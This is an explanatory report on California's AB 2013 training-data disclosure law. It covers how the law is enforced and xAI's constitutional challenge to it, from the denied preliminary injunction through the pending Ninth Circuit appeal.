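The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what the law requires companies to disclose and what anyone makes them disclose accurately. Supporters of AI disclosure often compare it to food labelling. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled food products at random in 1994 and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The responsible agencies later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data is harder to check than vitamin content, because a regulator can have a cereal tested in a laboratory but can't recover a full list of sources from a finished model.

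Finally, there is an "impact gap" when a company publishes an accurate summary but neither its behavior nor the public's understanding changes. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research that found most people consider mandatory disclosures neither understandable nor useful.

Supporters of AB 2013 think even general summaries are worth having. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) compare them to an ingredient label. Both are lawyers at a nonprofit that has filed a brief defending the law. They argue that companies using AI to hire people, and financial professionals with duties to their clients, need information about training data to judge their legal exposure. They also cite the discovery of child sexual abuse images in a widely used training set. Another supporter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that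 removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to build chemical or biological weapons. It adds that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed that data unless the developer discloses something about what it used.

AB 2013 doesn't go far enough to address most of these examples. Many hiring tools are predictive rather than generative, so the law doesn't cover them. Researchers found the abuse images by inspecting the dataset itself, and a high-level summary would not have revealed them. On its California page, OpenAI says only that it processes data to improve "performance and accuracy", not whether it removes instructions for making weapons.

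A better argument for the summaries is that even a vague one commits a company to something outsiders can check. Because Anthropic had published a statement, Johnston could compare it with court records, the company's own system card and another developer's figures, and write about the discrepancies. Business customers may also benefit a little. A firm that reads OpenAI's page learns that OpenAI may train on what users type unless they opt out, and can set a rule for its staff. But the summaries are of little use for comparing the training data of rival products, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's differ mainly in how much each company chose to write.

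### Who can enforce the law

Enforcement is expected to come through the Unfair Competition Law, which lets the Attorney General, district attorneys, and some city and county lawyers sue a business for breaking another law. Shen and colleagues give the maximum civil penalty as $2,500 per violation. The total could vary widely depending on what a court counts as a violation. A missing summary might count once, for $2,500, or once for each affected user, which would come to $2.5 billion for a million Californians. By comparison, fines for breaking the EU AI Act's transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

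Private parties can also sue, but only if they lost money or property because of the violation, and they can't collect penalties. A court could order the developer to comply or to pay back what it took from them. The loss requirement is a serious obstacle for the illustrator. She may well have lost income because a model can imitate her drawings, but she would have to show that she lost it because the developer failed to post an adequate summary. A customer who paid for a chatbot after reading a false statement about its data could more easily connect the loss to the violation.

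Shen and colleagues add that developers have an incentive to stay silent. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books gives evidence to people who might sue it for infringement, where far more money is at stake. It may rationally prefer to risk the smaller penalty for saying too little.

California's Justice Department, which the Attorney General runs, asked for one position and $340,000 in 2025–26, then $329,000 a year, to monitor compliance and enforce the law, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2025). The money would come from the Unfair Competition Law Fund, which holds penalties from earlier cases and was expected to end 2025–26 with $361.8 million. The Legislature had passed AB 2013 as a bill with no fiscal effect. The state's Legislative Analyst noted the mismatch but did not object to the request.

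The position was one of nine requested, at a total cost of $2.2 million, to carry out eight new laws (California Assembly Budget Committee, 2025). In March 2025 the staff of both committees recommended holding the request open for a later decision. Even if the request were approved, one person would have to cover every generative AI product offered to Californians, from the largest chatbots to small companies' fine-tuned models. A separate bill would have set up a team of AI specialists in the Attorney General's office, but a committee held the bill in August 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 69*, 2025).

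No guidance, public inquiry or enforcement action from the Attorney General on AB 2013 had come to light by early December 2026, though the office may have made inquiries it hasn't announced. In January, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reported that the Attorney General had not issued guidance or begun enforcing the law. At the end of November, Popular AI still described enforcement only as something a developer could face.

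## Does the law violate the US Constitution?

No court has given a final answer. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint as calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI has since merged with SpaceX and now also goes by SpaceXAI, but the case is still called X.AI LLC v. Bonta.

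xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on 16 January, makes three claims: that AB 2013 takes the company's property without paying for it, forces it to speak, and is too vague to obey. The motion asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law while the lawsuit went on. To get one, xAI had to show that it would probably win. It also had to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that this harm outweighed any harm to the state, and that an injunction would serve the public interest.

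Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court in Riverside, refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. (Some reports say 5 March, but MLex published *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) on the 4th.) He found that xAI had not shown it would probably win any of its three claims. He did not rule that the law is constitutional, and he said several times that more evidence might change his mind.

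He did find that xAI had standing, meaning enough at stake to bring the case. This was open to question because xAI had already posted a summary. The company called it a precaution that revealed no trade secrets, and said California might find it insufficient. The day before the ruling, *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026) reported xAI's complaint that the state had not properly told the court whether it planned any enforcement. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, Bernal relied on the fact that xAI had only partly complied and that the state had not ruled out enforcement. Another developer with a thin summary could presumably sue on the same basis, without waiting for the state to act.

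### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. xAI claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. It gives the example of a developer building a model for legal work. Everyone knows to collect opinions from court websites, but a developer that also uses a less obvious source, such as the legal site Justia, might gain an advantage that it would lose once rivals learned of the source.

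xAI's main argument is that AB 2013 takes its property outright. The right to exclude others is a basic part of owning any property, and it is nearly all that the owner of a trade secret has, since publication permanently ends the secret. As a fallback, xAI argues that the law amounts to a "regulatory taking". A court deciding that claim weighs the owner's economic loss, what the owner could reasonably expect when it invested, and the character of the government's action. xAI began building models in spring 2023, about ten months before Irwin introduced her bill, and says it expected existing trade-secret law to protect its work.

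That expectation is harder to claim for Grok 3 and Grok 4, which xAI released in February and July 2025, after Newsom had signed AB 2013. Monsanto also helps xAI less than it first appears, because the Supreme Court found a possible taking only for data that the company had submitted while federal law promised to keep it confidential.

Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but he found only "generalized, abstract pleading" about xAI's own (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The company hadn't shown that its datasets differed from its competitors', according to JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". The Justia example fits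 that description because it concerns an imaginary developer, not xAI. California also argues on appeal that xAI hasn't identified any specific secret it would have to publish. xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect, Popular AI reports.

A company that names its secret in a public filing loses it, but courts can take such evidence under seal. xAI's own motion cites an order that protects OpenAI's training data in a copyright case. If xAI has unusual datasets, it can probably fix this defect by describing them under seal.

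The claim's other weakness, which is harder to fix, is that it depends on California demanding more detail than xAI has already given, and California hasn't publicly done so. xAI says that the summary it has posted reveals no trade secrets, so if that summary satisfies AB 2013, the law has taken nothing. The company also says that the "whether" questions, such as whether its data include personal information, would expose secrets only if they require more than a yes or no.

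### Vagueness

A law violates due process if ordinary people can't tell what it requires, or if it gives officials no standard for enforcing it. xAI argues that AB 2013 is too vague, citing the undefined word "dataset", the open-ended list of topics, and the mismatch between data used to "train" a system and data used in its "development". It also says it can't know whether a high-level summary should be "100 words or 100 pages".

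*California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of Bernal's answer. He conceded that "high-level summary" was not especially clear, but thought the list of topics after it made up for that. He also thought the list could probably be open-ended, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has upheld laws with no list of factors at all. He noted that xAI had used "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint and hadn't claimed that people in the industry found the word ambiguous.

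The point about "dataset" only partly answers xAI's objection, because a company can use the word without trouble and still not know whether its web crawl counts as one dataset or a million. But xAI would have to show more than a few hard cases, and Bernal thought the record had too little evidence of that.

Bernal left open the mismatch between "train" and "development", because resolving it would take evidence of what the Legislature intended and how the industry uses the words. He also declined to decide what a developer owes when it adapts someone else's model. xAI hadn't said that it had such a model, and he understood it to be challenging the law only as applied to itself, although its January motion had also called the law vague on its face. The call-centre chatbot firm would therefore have to raise its problem in a case of its own.

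### Compelled speech

The claim with the widest consequences is based on the First Amendment, which protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak. The right not to speak covers even plain facts. Yet governments often require companies to state facts, for instance on food and medicine labels. Courts judge these requirements by tests of varying strictness, and much of the case depends on which test applies to AB 2013.

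| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most speech outside commerce, when a law singles it out by content | A compelling interest, and a law closely fitted to it | xAI |
| Central Hudson (intermediate) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, by means no more extensive than necessary | Judge Bernal |
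| Zauderer (lenient) | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures that a business must make about its products or services | A reasonable link to a proper government interest, and no unjustified or undue burden | California |

The Zauderer test is less strict than the Central Hudson test, though some press accounts of the case say the opposite. It is named after a 1985 Supreme Court decision that let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee unless you win" to mention that losing clients might still owe costs.

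xAI wants strict scrutiny because AB 2013 dictates the content of what it must publish. It relies on Riley v. National Federation of the Blind (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their money reached the charity. Its closest precedent is X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a case brought by Musk's social media company. There the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report on their terms of service and content moderation, including how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

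xAI also argues that AB 2013 discriminates by viewpoint. It says the law favours some ideas over others by exempting security, aviation and defence systems. It also cites the Senate's analysis of the bill, which mentions identifying and mitigating biases, as evidence that California is indirectly trying to change what Grok says by targeting its training data. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought the exemption argument was weak because an exemption based on a system's purpose doesn't obviously favour a viewpoint. It also pointed out that the law doesn't require developers to report on bias.

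Bernal rejected the viewpoint argument. The words xAI quoted about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, not from any legislator or the bill's text. He saw no sign that the statute was part of a plan to regulate or censor models based on their training data.

#### Why a data summary counts as commercial speech

Commercial speech usually means speech that does no more than propose a transaction, such as an advertisement. A page about training data offers nothing for sale. But the Ninth Circuit has widened the category for disclosures that the government compels, which can be commercial if they inform people about an actual or potential transaction. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) (LASST), the nonprofit where Whitmer and Rashkovich work, traces this wider rule to Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers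 of America v. Stolfi (2025), which upheld an Oregon law on reporting drug prices. The judges reasoned that a test designed for voluntary advertising is poorly suited to reports that companies write because the law requires them.

Bernal thought AB 2013 helped people choose between AI models. For example, a consumer might want to know whether a model had learned from medical or scientific data before relying on it for medical or scientific questions, and he saw "nothing political" about that. Some people might use the training data summaries to avoid models they suspect of political bias, but he considered that only one of many reasons to use them, and one that consumers are entitled to have.

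AB 2013 differs from the law in X Corp. because giving the dates of a web crawl doesn't require a company to take a position on a disputed question, as defining hate speech does. The distinction seems sound for most of the twelve topics. It's less clear for the description of how the datasets serve the system's purpose, which calls for some judgement, though hardly political judgement.

Having put the disclosures in the commercial category, Bernal still had to choose between the two lower tests. He was inclined to see the disclosures as factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which is what Zauderer requires. He nevertheless chose Central Hudson, because the Supreme Court has made little use of Zauderer outside rules against misleading advertising, and AB 2013 isn't about advertising at all. (His order attributes the request for Zauderer to xAI, which is odd, since xAI's motion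 asked for strict scrutiny and never cited the case.)

LASST thinks he chose wrongly. It relies on cases including CTIA v. City of Berkeley (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit applied Zauderer to a rule requiring phone shops to tell customers about radio-frequency exposure. That rule was not meant to correct deceptive advertisements. But it was about safety, and a court could see a phone warning as more pressing than a count of data points.

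#### A "distinct possibility"

Under Central Hudson, the dispute is mainly about whether the disclosures help consumers. xAI argues that consumers care how a model performs, and that test results, such as those in the "model cards" it publishes, are more useful to them than the sources or sizes of datasets. It also argues that only rivals have the expertise to exploit the dataset details. CalChamber made a similar point to the Legislature in 2024.

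Bernal replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But The Volokh Conspiracy quotes his warning that evidence might yet show the summaries to be of limited use for important decisions, or the law to be more extensive than necessary. Satisfying "consumer curiosity" is generally not a good enough reason to compel speech. Although the state would have to justify the law at trial, xAI had to show at this stage that the state would probably fail. Bernal concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood.

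The lack of detail in the published summaries helps and hurts both sides. If a summary as short as OpenAI's five paragraphs satisfies the law, the law burdens developers very little, but xAI can fairly ask how "trillions of tokens" helps anyone choose a chatbot. If the law requires developers to name their datasets, the disclosures are more useful to the public, but xAI's trade-secret claim is stronger. California's safest position is that the law requires more detail than OpenAI's summary but not a list of named datasets.

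### The appeal

xAI appealed on 17 March. Nine days later, in a friend-of-the-court brief in a separate Supreme Court case, xAI (2026) argued that laws compelling speech typically trigger strict scrutiny, and that the Ninth Circuit's approach has "no limiting principle". Its opening brief in its own appeal, No. 26-1591, followed in May. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes the company's view that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom".

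MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that California replied on 15 July that information to help consumers compare AI models is "classic commercial speech". Bernal has paused the case in his own court until the appeal is over, according to Popular AI, so he won't get the evidence he wanted before then.

Several groups filed briefs on California's side in July:

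- Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief from the free-speech institute at Columbia University. It argues for a relaxed test wherever a law promotes accurate information about commercial products, and sees no sign of an undue burden on xAI. Support from an organisation that exists to defend the First Amendment is useful to the state.
- LASST filed with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. It stresses how little the law asks for: no datasets, source code or proprietary algorithms. It also argues that the state has substantial interests beyond protecting consumers, which would help if the court doubts that shoppers read the summaries.
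- The Center for AI and Digital Policy and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI filed with a group of AI researchers. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes their warning that undisclosed data can conceal "benchmark contamination", which occurs when a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. This is a good reply to xAI's argument about model cards, because a contaminated test score overstates what the model can do. But a developer could meet AB 2013's requirements without revealing the overlap.

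Judges Rawlinson, Smith and Forrest heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is hard for California because almost any fact about a product might interest some buyer, and AB 2013's list of topics is open-ended. The state could point to limits in existing law. Under X Corp. it can't easily make companies give opinions on disputed subjects, and under Central Hudson it needs a better reason than buyers' curiosity. But the Central Hudson limit restrains the state less if California asks for a more lenient test.

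The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers still have to post their summaries in the meantime.

### What a ruling would mean for other laws

Other AI laws also depend on compelled disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists Illinois's SB 315 as another law the case could affect.

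xAI's broadest win would be a ruling that AB 2013 is subject to strict scrutiny and fails it. Few disclosure laws of any kind would then be safe from similar challenges. A ruling under Central Hudson would be less drastic, but states would need evidence that each disclosure serves its purpose. Transformer expects that even this ruling would give companies firmer ground to sue and could hold up legislation. Applying Zauderer would protect disclosure laws best.

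If xAI won only on vagueness or trade secrets, the ruling would mostly affect only AB 2013. The Legislature could fix the vagueness by defining the law's terms. It could address the trade-secret objection by letting developers withhold confidential details, though the summaries might then contain even less.

Even a clear win for California might not settle whether SB 53 is constitutional. Bernal upheld AB 2013 for now as a law that gives people facts for choosing a product. A safety plan under SB 53 contains a company's judgements about which dangers are serious and what to do about them, and its main readers are probably regulators and researchers. A court could find such a plan closer to the reports in X Corp. than to an ingredient label. A ruling for California also wouldn't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits, though judges there would read it.

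Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the law and joined LASST's brief, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low", but that a win would close off "a whole avenue of public transparency". The judges could avoid most of these questions by agreeing with Bernal that xAI hasn't yet proved enough, and sending the case back to him to hear the evidence.
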